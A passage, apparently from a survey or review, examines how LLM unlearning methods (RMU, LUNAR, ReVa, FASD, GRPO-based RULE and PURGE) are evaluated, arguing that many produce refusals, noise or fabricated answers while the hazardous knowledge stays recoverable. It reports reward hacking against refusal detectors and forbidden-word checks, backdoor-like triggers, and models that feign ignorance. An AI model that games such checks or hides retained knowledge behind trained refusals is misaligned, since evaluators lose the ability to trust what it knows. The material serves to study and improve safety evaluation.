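*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, compared Zephyr's activations on hazardous prompts before and after RMU. They began to differ markedly at the layer the loss targets, where the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger in norm. The note concludes that RMU roughly teaches the model to add a large random vector on hazardous topics and to do nothing otherwise. This is close to the circuit the Alignment Forum post had warned about.

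### What RMU models say about the forget set

When the note's author asked the RMU model about drug resistance in influenza, it wrote "The", followed by a long run of blank lines. It answered a question about a processor's instruction set with "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after". The original Zephyr had answered both questions in normal English. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes such replies to the randomized activations, which lead to low-confidence logits, so the model picks tokens that are wrong or make no sense.

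Other replies are fluent but false. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, an RMU model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of heart risks. Asked the same multiple-choice question twice, an RMU model could also change its answer. The paper rates RMU the best of nine methods at forgetting while staying useful, but found that it seldom admits to not knowing, even after a strong reminder that it may. (ReVa, the paper's own method, trains RMU models further to make them admit it.)

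Fabrication is weak evidence against ignorance, because ordinary language models also make things up when they don't know. The gibberish is stronger evidence, because a model that had never read a virology paper could still parse a question about viruses and reply in sentences. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) finds that even one token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make RMU-type models misbehave, and compares such tokens to the triggers of a backdoor attack. A reference model never trained on the forget set would not be expected to break down because a question about hospital opening hours mentioned a virus.

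### LUNAR

LUNAR moves the activations to a place where the model already produces coherent refusals. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, collect reference prompts that the original model declines to answer. These are either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. The average activation on these prompts, minus the average on the forget set, gives a vector $r$. Training then shifts the forget-set activations by $r$ and holds the retain-set activations in place. With the scaling factor $c$ that appears when *TULIP* (2026) restates the method, the loss is

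$$L_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\lVert a_\ell(x) - a^0_\ell(x) - c\,r\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\lVert a_\ell(x) - a^0_\ell(x)\rVert$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the output of one component of the layer, the MLP, and training changes only the last weight matrix in that component.

In the two-number example, with $r = (-4, 5)$ and $c = 1$, the activations $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ move to $(-1, 6)$ and $(-2, 7)$. The difference between them is still $(1, -1)$, so LUNAR's target preserves the information about which question the user asked, whereas RMU's target would erase it.

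Shen and colleagues note that a single matrix multiplication is simple enough for the least-squares version of this problem to have an exact solution. It shows what the loss asks for. Write $W_0$ for the original matrix and $h$ for its input. The new matrix should give $W_0 h$ on retain-set tokens and $W_0 h + r$ on forget-set tokens, so the change to the matrix should contribute $r$ on the forget set and nothing on the retain set. Leaving aside a small stabilizing term, the best fit is

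$$\hat W h = W_0 h + (w \cdot h)\, r$$

where $w$ is the vector that brings $w \cdot h$ as close as possible to 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retain-set tokens. In other words, $w$ is a detector for the forget set, and $r$ is the switch to refusing. The original matrix is still there in full.

Actual training only approximates this solution. Shen and colleagues attacked the resulting models in several ways and recovered little. However, *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, an informal test, found a change of nearly this form and reports that the forgotten answers could still be recovered.

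The model's outputs also affect the choice of layer. Shen and colleagues pick the layer for which the model's replies most resemble a sentence such as "I apologize that I don't have access to this information" and least resemble a refusal on grounds of harm. The training loss does not include this similarity. One of their main measures of success, "refusal quality", is again the similarity between replies and a set of refusal phrases.

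They state that the unlearned model should closely mimic a retrained one, which they expect to say that it can't answer. Their own reference model did something else. Asked for the date of an invented contract between two companies, which was 06-02-1998, it guessed 05-09-2002. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date. Their "deviation score" combines word overlap on the two data sets:

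$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_F^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_R)^2}$$

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero requires no overlap with the right answers on the forget set. On the contract data, with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the never-trained reference scored 34.1. On refusal quality, where higher is better, LUNAR scored 0.677 and the reference scored 0.355. LUNAR scores better on both measures than a model that really lacks the information, so a good score cannot mean that LUNAR resembles such a model.

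### Where the loss acts and what it aims at

Where a loss is computed and what it trains the model to do are separate choices, but papers often discuss them together. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, contrasts NPO, which works in "output space", with RMU, which changes hidden representations. That contrast is accurate, but it would group LUNAR with RMU and separate it from "I don't know" training, even though LUNAR and "I don't know" training produce much the same replies.

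| Where the loss acts | Target: noise | Target: an ignorance-like state | Target: a never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Random answers, maximum entropy | "I don't know" training, ELM | Matching the reference's token probabilities |
| Activations | RMU | LUNAR | Matching the reference's activations |

Gradient ascent and NPO have no fixed target, since they only push the model away from the old answer. The last column describes possible losses more than established methods, because anyone who had the reference model could use it instead. The closest established method is training on generic replacement text, as in *Who's Harry Potter?*, since a plausible wrong continuation is roughly what a model that had not read the books might write.

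*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applied the loss at the same location as RMU but replaced RMU's random vector with a direction that represents truthfulness. The models still counted as unlearned by the usual measure, low WMDP accuracy, and they did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The target therefore doesn't have to be random to lower WMDP accuracy. It may be enough to move the activations far from the values that later layers normally receive.

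In other classifications too, an internal loss need not aim at removal. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation and LUNAR as refusal, alongside "I don't know" training. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention. They place RMU and LUNAR among the methods that aim at suppression, and gradient ascent among those that aim at removal. That is a strange category for RMU, whose developers said they wanted the knowledge gone. Sorting by intention also gives little information about results, because a method meant to remove knowledge can end up suppressing it.

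### Whether internal losses escape the effect

The argument for RMU is that its loss does not refer to answer letters, refusals or the probability of a right answer. A model trained to say "I don't know" passes a refusal test because it was trained to give that reply. RMU instead scrambles the model's activations on research papers, and the model passes only if this also reduces its accuracy to chance on questions outside its training data. Li and colleagues also tested 122 biosecurity questions that they had kept private as too sensitive, and accuracy was about the same as on WMDP, both before and after unlearning. In a comparison of eight methods, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found that RMU was robust to altered prompts, while some of those prompts recovered much of the knowledge from models unlearned with ELM, whose loss acts on outputs.

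This does make a pass more informative than it would be after training on the test's own quantity. But a model that detects the topic and adds noise would pass all these tests too. The private questions are about the same subject, and rewording a hazardous question usually leaves it recognizably hazardous. Robustness of this kind shows that the detector is broad, which is useful for safety, without showing that the facts have left the weights. (Researchers can also tune RMU's settings on WMDP accuracy, which brings the test back in by another route.)

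Scrambled activations are also a proxy for ignorance, but a poor one, because the never-trained reference model doesn't have them. Tests of a model's internals can then suffer the same incidental Goodhart effect as tests of its outputs. For example, Li and colleagues trained classifiers, or probes, on the activations of their RMU models and took the near-chance results as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information. But the RMU loss had trained the models to replace those same activations with noise, so a failed probe on an RMU model is weaker evidence than the same failure on a model trained only on outputs.

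RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, so they may still be able to use the knowledge if the noise is removed. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that cancelling the added vector made the model coherent again and restored a large share of its lost WMDP accuracy, more for biology than for cybersecurity, though a substantial gap remained in both. The note suggests that RMU had reused some neurons that once served the hazardous topics, which would damage the knowledge itself, but its preliminary checks were inconclusive. One of the WMDP paper's authors replied that they were no longer sure whether to class RMU as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

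Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model, so a recovered answer may not have been there before. This objection matters for tests that retrain the model on related facts, but it seems weak here because cancelling one vector per topic could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of different questions. RMU thus appears to mix suppression with some removal. The case for removal is weaker for LUNAR, because its loss requires only a detector for the targeted content and a shift in activations.

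### What an internal criterion would need

To track removal, a measure of activations must compare the unlearned model with a reference model that never trained on the forget set, not with noise. Measuring the distance between their activations is not enough, because two networks trained from different random starting points can encode the same information along different directions. One could train the same kinds of probe on both models and require that the probes recover no more about the forget set from the unlearned model than from the reference. With invented data such as TOFU's, both models can start from the same base model, so comparing activations directly makes more sense.

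The comparison would also need to cover what the later layers can do with normal input, since noise at layer 7 gives no information about the weights at layer 20. The measure could not be used in the loss or to choose settings. Once a method has trained a model against one kind of probe, that probe's failure is no more informative than a low answer probability after gradient ascent.

Even a model that closely matches the never-trained reference on the forget set's own text could keep abilities it learned from that text. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might be unable to reproduce any of those solutions but still solve hard problems that the reference can't.

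## Experiments that check whether "I don't know" answers reflect missing knowledge

A model that answers "I don't know" may lack the knowledge, or it may only have learned to give that reply. One way to find out is to change the meaning of the "I don't know" option and see whether the model still picks it. Another is to rule out refusals and see which answer the model prefers.

Gu, Du and colleagues ran both kinds of check on nine unlearning methods in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026). They used Zephyr-7B and a second model of similar size, and took the forget set and test questions from the biology part of WMDP. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse. Three others (RMU, its variant BLUR, and maximum entropy) push activations or outputs towards noise. The other five belong to the gradient-ascent family: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions trained with SAM, a modified optimizer.

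Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model honest if it keeps its other abilities and answers questions about the forget set with "I don't know", even when the user asks again.

### Replacing the "I don't know" option

WMDP questions have four options, A to D. Gu and colleagues added a fifth, E, which read "I don't know", and counted how often each model picked it. They then left E in the same place but changed its text to an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and counted again. A model that picks E because it doesn't know the answer has no reason to pick a remark about the weather, so its second rate should be much lower. These are the results for the second model:

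| Method | Picks E when it reads "I don't know" | Picks E when it is irrelevant | Accuracy on the four-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.14% | 2.36% | 71.09% |
| IDK+AP | 9.77% | 1.86% | 70.70% |
| NPO | 71.01% | 71.12% | 27.65% |
| NPO with SAM | 57.14% | 57.14% | 26.39% |
| SimNPO | 57.17% | 57.23% | 28.44% |
| GradDiff | 0.90% | 0.82% | 27.81% |

This model was probably Llama-3-8B, which is listed in both the caption of the paper's table and the description of the set-up, although Qwen3-8B appears in the text accompanying the table.

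The NPO model picked option E on 71% of the questions when E was "I don't know", and just as often when E was an irrelevant sentence. The meaning of the option made no difference, so the first column alone doesn't show that the model admits its ignorance. The original model picked E about five times as often when E was "I don't know" as when it was the irrelevant sentence, which shows that the control can detect a meaningful choice.

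The figures also suggest that the prompt format determined which letter the NPO and SimNPO models picked, and that the question had almost no influence. The paper lists seven prompt formats, which vary line breaks, capital letters and option labels, and the rates look like averages over all seven. A model that picked E on every question in four formats and on none in the other three would have an average rate of 4/7, or 57.14%, with a standard deviation across formats of 49.49%. The paper reports exactly these values for NPO with SAM, and SimNPO's values are within a tenth of a point of them. NPO's values are close to what a model would get by picking E on every question in five formats and on none in the other two.

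Gu and colleagues say the rates are high because gradient-ascent models avoid options A to D. This explanation doesn't fit GradDiff, which almost never picked E although its four-option accuracy was also near chance. Perhaps a badly damaged model settles on one letter for each format, often E for NPO and some other letter for GradDiff.

In a further control, Gu and colleagues placed the extra option at random among the five positions, so a model that guessed or always picked the same letter would choose it 20% of the time. NPO picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. The rates were 20.77% and 19.87% for SimNPO, and 19.71% and 17.88% for GradDiff. The gap was only slightly larger for RMU (18.32% and 15.51%) and was again largest for the original model (9.87% and 3.69%).

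IDK+AP picked the irrelevant sentence 19.61% of the time in this version, although the paper says the model still answers most of the biology questions correctly. The paper doesn't explain this odd result.

These controls show that a high "I don't know" rate on a multiple-choice test can be unrelated to ignorance, but they don't establish that the NPO and SimNPO models still know the biology. Those models' four-option accuracy was close to chance, and the damage that made them insensitive to the question may also have destroyed some of the knowledge.

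### Confident but damaged models

Gu and colleagues also measured the entropy of each model's first output token over the whole vocabulary. A model that gave each of the letters A to E a probability of 20% would have an entropy of 1.61, while one that gave E 97% and split the rest evenly among the other four would have an entropy of about 0.18. A model that lacked the knowledge, and whose probabilities reflected that, should be nearer 1.61. But the gradient-ascent and NPO models had extremely low entropy, which means they put nearly all the probability on one token, and which token they chose hardly depended on the question.

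Better-calibrated confidence would not be strong evidence of missing knowledge either. *Calibration vs Decision Making* (2026) found that unlearned models kept a low calibration error, meaning their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but relied more on superficial word cues.

The same models had lost most of their general usefulness. The original Zephyr answered 1,591 world-knowledge questions correctly, while GradDiff, NPO and the two SAM versions each answered 53 correctly and scored 0% on following instructions. Four separately trained models are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so 53 is probably the score that any model with unusable output gets.

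Their MMLU scores, between 42% and 46%, don't reflect how severe the damage was. Like WMDP, MMLU doesn't require the model to write anything, so a model can score well above chance without being able to produce a usable answer. SimNPO damaged Zephyr less, leaving it with 1,332 correct answers and an instruction-following score of 95.4%, but the second model's instruction-following score after SimNPO was 0.8%.

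### Refusals in free-text answers

Gu and colleagues turned about 1,200 items from the WMDP biology test into open questions by removing the answer options. They counted how many replies were refusals or statements of uncertainty, with and without a reminder to the model to refuse if it wasn't confident. The original Zephyr refused 1.85% of the questions and the RMU model 1.36%. When they trained the RMU model further on refusals, using the IDK+AP recipe, the rate rose to 63.41%.

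When a model refused to answer, Gu and colleagues followed up with a yes-or-no question, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The refusal-trained RMU model refused and then confirmed its refusal on only 26.17% of all questions, and it withdrew nearly three in five of its refusals. They conclude that such training produces a "brittle façade" and that the model's refusals don't express genuine self-knowledge.

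The results for IDK+AP alone are more direct evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. On the second model, IDK+AP lowered WMDP accuracy only from 71.09% to 70.70%. This resembles the worked example of "I don't know" training, in which the ranking of the answers stayed the same. However, the IDK+AP model refused only 15.01% of the open questions, compared with 5.92% for the original. Its high accuracy therefore shows that the training barely affected the knowledge, but few refusals could have masked that knowledge. For Zephyr, Gu and colleagues report both high accuracy and a relatively high refusal rate, which fits their interpretation better.

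The detector also counts different kinds of replies as refusals. It searches for phrases such as "I don't know", but also for "I can't answer", "unable to answer" and "sorry". It agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1-mini, which labelled 4,000 replies as a check. Judged by those labels, 87.6% of the replies the detector flagged were refusals, and it found 90.6% of all refusals. But this check doesn't show whether the detector can tell a claim of ignorance from a decision to withhold an answer.

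That difference matters because of how Gu and colleagues trained IDK+AP. They used another language model to turn biology papers into questions about bioweapons, then paired these with ten stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A person could say this truthfully while knowing the answer. If the model gives this refusal and then picks the right option on a multiple-choice test, the refusal withheld information but did not falsely claim ignorance.

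The follow-up question then becomes unfair. A model that declined for safety reasons and does know the answer should say "no" when someone asks whether it is sure that it doesn't know. The paper classifies that reply as denying ignorance, and so as a change of stance. (There is a further ambiguity: the refusal detector also counts a bare "No." as a refusal, and the stability score accepts any renewed refusal. By the published definitions, the same one-word reply could count both for and against the model.)

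Even when a model clearly withdraws its refusal, the withdrawal does not show that it has the knowledge, because the follow-up never asks for the answer. The model may only be deferring to a doubtful user. A test for hidden knowledge would need to ask the original question again after the withdrawal and check whether the new answer is right more often than chance.

### How often an ignorant model would refuse

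Gu and colleagues had no reference model that was never trained on this biology, so it is unclear what refusal rate to expect from a model that lacks the knowledge. Results from the original Zephyr give some idea. It answered 64.70% of the four-option questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the knowledge, it had the knowledge for only about 53% of the questions, since 53% plus a quarter of the remaining 47% is about 65%. Yet it refused fewer than 2% of the open-ended questions, so it evidently tended to answer even when it lacked the knowledge.

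A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has the knowledge. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) similarly argues that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize the limits of its knowledge but damages its ability to express them. A refusal rate of 60%, by contrast, looks like the product of training on refusals. If unlearning means making a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, such a rate may even be evidence against success, because an outsider can tell from it which topic somebody tried to remove.

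Gu and colleagues could reply that their goal isn't resemblance but helping users, for whom an invented drug description is worse than an honest refusal. A developer might reasonably prefer the model that refuses. But the refusal rate then measures how politely the model handles a topic, and researchers who report it as evidence of forgetting would give developers a new target to overfit. This would be another incidental Goodhart effect, caused by a test meant to expose an earlier one.

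### ReVa: moving activations towards refusal

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains for this kind of refusal. It starts from a model that has already gone through RMU and works as follows:

1. Ask the model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Illinois. A long instruction tells it to admit uncertainty and never make anything up.
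2. Record the activations at the last token before the reply, and average them over the 20 questions. This gives one vector $r_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.
3. Run text from the forget set through the model and train its activations at a chosen layer towards that vector.
4. Penalize changes on ordinary Wikipedia text, with a weight of 1,200.

The forget part of the loss is the same as RMU's, with $r_\ell$ in place of the random vector and a scaling constant of 0.8. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 worked best. Training changes only one weight matrix in the layer's MLP and takes about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

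*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* derives its refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. ReVa uses unanswerable questions, which seem closer to ignorance. But as Gu and colleagues describe it, they don't subtract an average over answerable questions, so their vector also contains whatever all prompts of that form have in common, including the effect of the long instruction.

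ReVa raised the RMU model's refusal rate from 1.36% to 60.86%, and the model still refused after the follow-up on 45.42% of all questions, compared with 26.17% for refusal training. Applying ReVa to BLUR gave higher rates, 64.31% before the follow-up and 63.00% after it. The RMU-based version kept an MMLU score of 57.56% and answered 1,592 of the world-knowledge questions correctly, one more than the original. In a longer test with five rounds of reworded questions, its refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the last.

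These refusals did not carry over to multiple-choice tests. With ReVa at layer 18, the model picked "I don't know" on 3.18% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.50%, about the same as the original model. (Another table in the paper gives the first figure as 7.18%.) If ReVa had made the model aware that it lacked the knowledge, we would expect some effect here too. The model seems to have learned something closer to a way of replying to open questions.

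Gu and colleagues also applied ReVa directly to the original Zephyr, without RMU. Accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 64.73%, and the model refused only 2.43% of the open questions. They call this superficial refusal, although the model rarely refused. They take the result to mean that the model's knowledge must be disrupted before it can learn to refuse properly. That may be right, but ReVa may instead be too weak to override an answer the model can easily produce, and may work after RMU because the scrambled activations no longer strongly favor an answer. Both explanations predict the same failure, and neither settles how much knowledge RMU removed. Gu and colleagues say that they didn't study relearning attacks in depth.

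### Forced choice when the knowledge is still there

A useful test case is a model that refuses everything but certainly still has the knowledge. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, built two such cases with Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text. They fine-tuned it on portraits and biographies of invented people, then used 120 four-option questions about the 5% of people in the forget set.

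Neither case changes the weights. In the "prompt-only" case, the prompt includes an added instruction to reply with exactly "I don't know". The "steering" case adds a vector to the last layer's activations while the model runs. This vector is the average difference between activations from prompts that ask for a refusal and activations from prompts that ask for an answer.

Chen and colleagues also ran a forced-choice version of the test. They report the accuracy and the margin, which is the log-probability of the right letter minus that of the strongest wrong one:

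| Model | Replies with exactly "I don't know" | Ordinary accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 61.67% | 64.17% | +1.30 |
| Prompt-only | 100% | 0% | 43.33% | −0.24 |
| Steering | 92.5% | 0% | 45.83% | +0.16 |
| FASD | 70% | 5% | 15.83% | −3.69 |

The prompt-only model looks like a complete success on the first two measures, even though it has undergone no unlearning. Both models score well above 25% on forced choice, which shows that much of the knowledge is still there.

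Forced choice recovers only about half of the original model's lead over chance, even though the weights of the two refusing versions still contain whatever let the original score 64.17%. Presumably the instruction or the vector also disturbs the ranking of the letters. A drop in forced-choice accuracy therefore doesn't prove that part of the knowledge is gone. The margin also drops, and is slightly negative for the prompt-only model, even though that model still ranks the right letter first far more often than chance.

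The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method, FASD (forget-aware self-distillation). One part of its loss works like NPO but applies only to the words that contain the answer, such as the person's name. Another trains the model to reply like a frozen copy of the original that has been told it doesn't recognize the person. A third protects answers about other people. When they removed each part in turn, the model trained without the loss on the answer words still scored 4.10 out of 5 for the quality of its refusals and 4.90 for not revealing the answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. But it got 50% right in forced choice, so its preference for the right answer was largely intact.

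The full method got 19 of 120 forced-choice questions right (15.83%), where guessing would get about 30. A margin of −3.69 means the right letter was typically about one-fortieth as likely as the strongest wrong one. A score below chance can be a sign of knowledge, so Chen and colleagues checked whether an attacker could exploit it. When they ranked the four letters by probability, the right answer came first 19 times, second and third 36 times each, and last 29 times, so the model had not simply learned to put it last. An attacker who always picked the last-ranked letter would do no better than chance, and the best fixed rank would give only 30%. When the researchers moved every answer through all four positions, average accuracy was 27.71%.

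In the same paper, FASD did less well on the benchmark's reworded questions and altered portraits of the same people. The FASD model still chose the right option 40% of the time, compared with 60.83% for the original, and the overlap of its written answers with the reference answers fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. FASD worked much better on the multiple-choice questions with a smaller version of the model, which chose the right option 7.5% of the time. The larger model's results suggest that FASD acts mainly on questions and pictures close to those it trained on, as a detector for the forget set would. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the questions alone, with the original portraits, did not bring the answers back.

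Chen and colleagues don't report how Qwen3-VL did on the same questions before fine-tuning, when it had never seen the invented people. That score would make these numbers easier to interpret. It might have been above 25%, because a portrait gives hints about someone's age or background. Some of the 40% could also come from guesses based on such hints. If so, 15.83% would be even further below what an ignorant model would score.

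### Training on false answers

Training on false answers, as in *Who's Harry Potter?*, can also make a model look ignorant on an accuracy test, but a wrong answer can be a trained reply, just like "I don't know". *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with suppression and refusal training in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using RWKU's questions about famous people.

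The retain cost is the loss of accuracy on the retain set divided by the loss of accuracy on the forget set. Simple training on false texts lowered Llama's forget-set accuracy from 0.923 to 0.624 and its retain-set accuracy from 0.921 to 0.532. Its retain cost was therefore $0.389/0.299 = 1.30$, meaning the model lost more accuracy on what it should have kept than on what it should have forgotten. The retain cost was 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO, and 0.61 and 0.92 for two other methods that use false answers.

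One problem is that the false texts contradict each other. One may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Ye and colleagues compared the training gradients of pairs of texts and found that they pointed in conflicting directions for nearly half the pairs of false texts, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true texts. When the researchers generated a consistent false biography for each person, forget-set accuracy dropped to 0.376, compared with 0.488 for inconsistent texts, while retain-set accuracy was almost the same. Forgetting did not improve in this way when the mixture contained only 10% inconsistent texts.

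The false answers also spread to other topics. On HaluEval, which tests whether models produce or accept made-up information, Llama's share of good results fell from 0.708 to 0.382 after the simple method and to about 0.45 after the other two. Ye and colleagues conclude that the training leaves a general bias towards fabrication. However, retain-set accuracy also fell considerably, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop. The results for Mistral are also less clear, because the simple method lowered its HaluEval score by 0.113, only slightly more than the 0.104 lost with one of the refusal methods.

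If the model has learned a habit of answering falsely, a false answer about Stephen King is weak evidence that it has lost the true one. Ye and colleagues didn't test for this directly, for example by checking how the model ranks the true answer against falsehoods it never trained on.

Ye and colleagues' results for refusal training show how the same problem can affect a test of honesty. Llama's HaluEval score rose from 0.708 to 0.851 with one refusal method and to 0.918 with another. The researchers suspect that these models were refusing too much and that HaluEval's scoring happened to reward it. Both refusal methods lowered Mistral's score.

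## Reinforcement learning with the test as the reward

The methods so far train the model on a loss and test it afterwards, even when the loss and the test measure nearly the same thing. Reinforcement learning can use the test itself as the reward. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from any check that works on finished text, such as a search for forbidden words or a refusal detector. Researchers use the same kinds of check to decide whether a model has forgotten something.

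### How GRPO works

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that became popular for training models on mathematics. Applied to unlearning, it works as follows:

1. Take a question about the forget set and sample several answers from the current model, for example eight.
2. Give each answer a score $r_i$, the reward.
3. Compare each score with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$.
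4. Make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Limit the size of each step and penalize drift from the starting model.
6. Repeat with new answers.

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it contains no forbidden word and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight answers score 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have an advantage of −0.58. Both successful answers become more likely, even if one is a refusal and the other a wrong guess. If all eight answers contain a forbidden word, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

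The reward depends only on the text, so a model can earn it by losing the knowledge, but also by refusing, changing the subject or using a synonym. GRPO reinforces whichever of these appears in the samples. This is the clearest case of the incidental Goodhart effect, because the detector used to test for forgetting also provides the training signal. With gradient ascent, showing that the loss and the test overlap takes some analysis.

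### RULE and PURGE

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about particular people, first with ordinary training on refusals and then with reinforcement learning. If Stephen King is the target, an answer to a question about him earns half the reward for matching a list of refusal patterns and half for naming him. An answer to a question about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling, earns half for not refusing and half for overlapping enough with the original model's answer.

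On RWKU, RULE lowered the forget score, which measures word overlap, from 76.9 to 27.7, but a model that had only learned to refuse would also score low. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that the model has acquired a general sense of which topics are off-limits, because it also refuses questions it didn't train on. A model that had only learned to detect the topic would refuse those questions too. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which makes RULE more efficient by reusing low-scoring answers, describes RULE as learning to refuse "rather than directly forgetting".

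*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) presents PURGE, a method that uses a list of 50 names and phrases for each target. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. The paper calls unlearning a "verifiable" task on this basis, but the program checks only that certain words are absent. The paper also cites the rise in average reward during training as support for its theorem about forbidden words, but that reward is what the model was trained to increase.

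On Phi-3-Mini, a small model, PURGE lowered overlap on RWKU's questions from 0.523 to 0.422, while NPO lowered it to 0.257. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that their reward works at the level of "surface token suppression" and that the model's internal representations may still contain the knowledge.

RULE and PURGE reward different answers. A refusal that mentions Stephen King by name can get full reward under RULE, but it gets none under PURGE if his name is on the list. A reference model never trained on the target material would probably repeat the name, since it could copy it from the question.

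Later work has changed how the answers are scored. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses a judge model to reward readable answers that don't disclose a chosen algorithm, then tests whether the trained model can reinvent it. If the training only suppressed the knowledge, a model that appears to reinvent the algorithm may be remembering it.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should LLMs Forget* that forgotten knowledge may remain in a model's token probabilities. They had no never-trained reference whose probabilities they could match, so they measured how the original model responds to invented facts and found that its probabilities were much more spread out than for facts it had memorized. Their method, KARU, therefore raises the entropy at the words that carry the answer. It also penalizes those words and rewards words associated with refusal.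 Rewarding refusal assumes that an ignorant model would refuse, but in the LUNAR experiments the never-trained reference guessed a wrong date.

### Four rewards in the same training set-up

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested how the choice of reward affects the result. They used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and ten targets from RWKU, including Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. They compared four rewards:

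- **Word list:** 1 if the answer contains nothing from PURGE's list for the target, and 0 otherwise.
- **Word list with a refusal penalty:** 0 if the answer contains a listed word. Otherwise 0.4, plus up to 0.6 more if a refusal detector considers the answer a non-refusal.
- **Rubric:** 0 for refusals and for answers that leak facts about the target, and 1 for a useful answer about the wider topic, with intermediate scores for answers in between. A language model does the judging.
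- **Refusal:** the detector's probability that the answer is a refusal.

They trained with each reward starting both from the original model (a "cold start") and from a model that had first had a supervised warm-up. The warm-up taught the model to move to a neighbouring topic. For instance, when asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, it should talk about martial arts in general without mentioning him.

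After training, a different language model labelled each model's answers to 60 new questions per target. "Semantic leakage" means that the answer reveals information specific to the target. An answer can have several labels, and changing the subject counts as avoidance, so one answer can be both evasive and useful. These are the median results for the 3B model:

| Training | Change in RWKU forget score | Semantic leakage | Refusal or avoidance | Useful on the wider topic |
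|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| Warm-up only | −0.083 | 0.892 | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Warm-up, then word list | −0.316 | 0.325 | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Warm-up, then word list with refusal penalty | −0.217 | 0.450 | 0.325 | 0.950 |
| Warm-up, then rubric | −0.218 | 0.017 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Warm-up, then refusal | −0.261 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.067 |

The benchmark score improved under all four rewards, but the models behaved very differently. The word list did best on the benchmark, although about a third of the model's answers to the new questions still leaked information. The rubric and the word list with a refusal penalty had almost the same benchmark score, but leakage was 1.7% for one and 45% for the other. This may be because a model can reveal a fact in words that don't overlap with the reference answer. The benchmark's questions, which include fill-in-the-blank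 items, may also lead to different behaviour than the audit's open questions do.

A large change in a model's behavior can also barely affect its benchmark score. After warm-up and training on the refusal reward, the 1.5B model refused or avoided every new question in the median case, but its RWKU forget score fell by only 0.024. The 7B model refused or avoided 95% of the new questions, and its score fell by 0.036. If these models had refused the benchmark's questions too, their word overlap would have dropped sharply. They evidently still answered many of them. This is some of the study's best evidence of suppression, because it means that much of the knowledge was still available and the refusals were tied to the kind of question used in training.

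The rubric gave the best combination of low leakage and useful answers, but the resulting behavior doesn't look much like ignorance. The 3B model trained with the rubric mentioned the target's name or an alias in only 2.5% of its answers. There would be no reason for a model never trained on text about Bruce Lee to avoid his name when it was in the question. The model must recognize that a question is about a target to avoid the name this consistently.

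### Shortcuts the rewards allowed

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but the behaviour the reward is meant to measure gets worse or fails to appear. Balbastre and colleagues found examples of this with both rewards that depend directly on the refusal detector's score.

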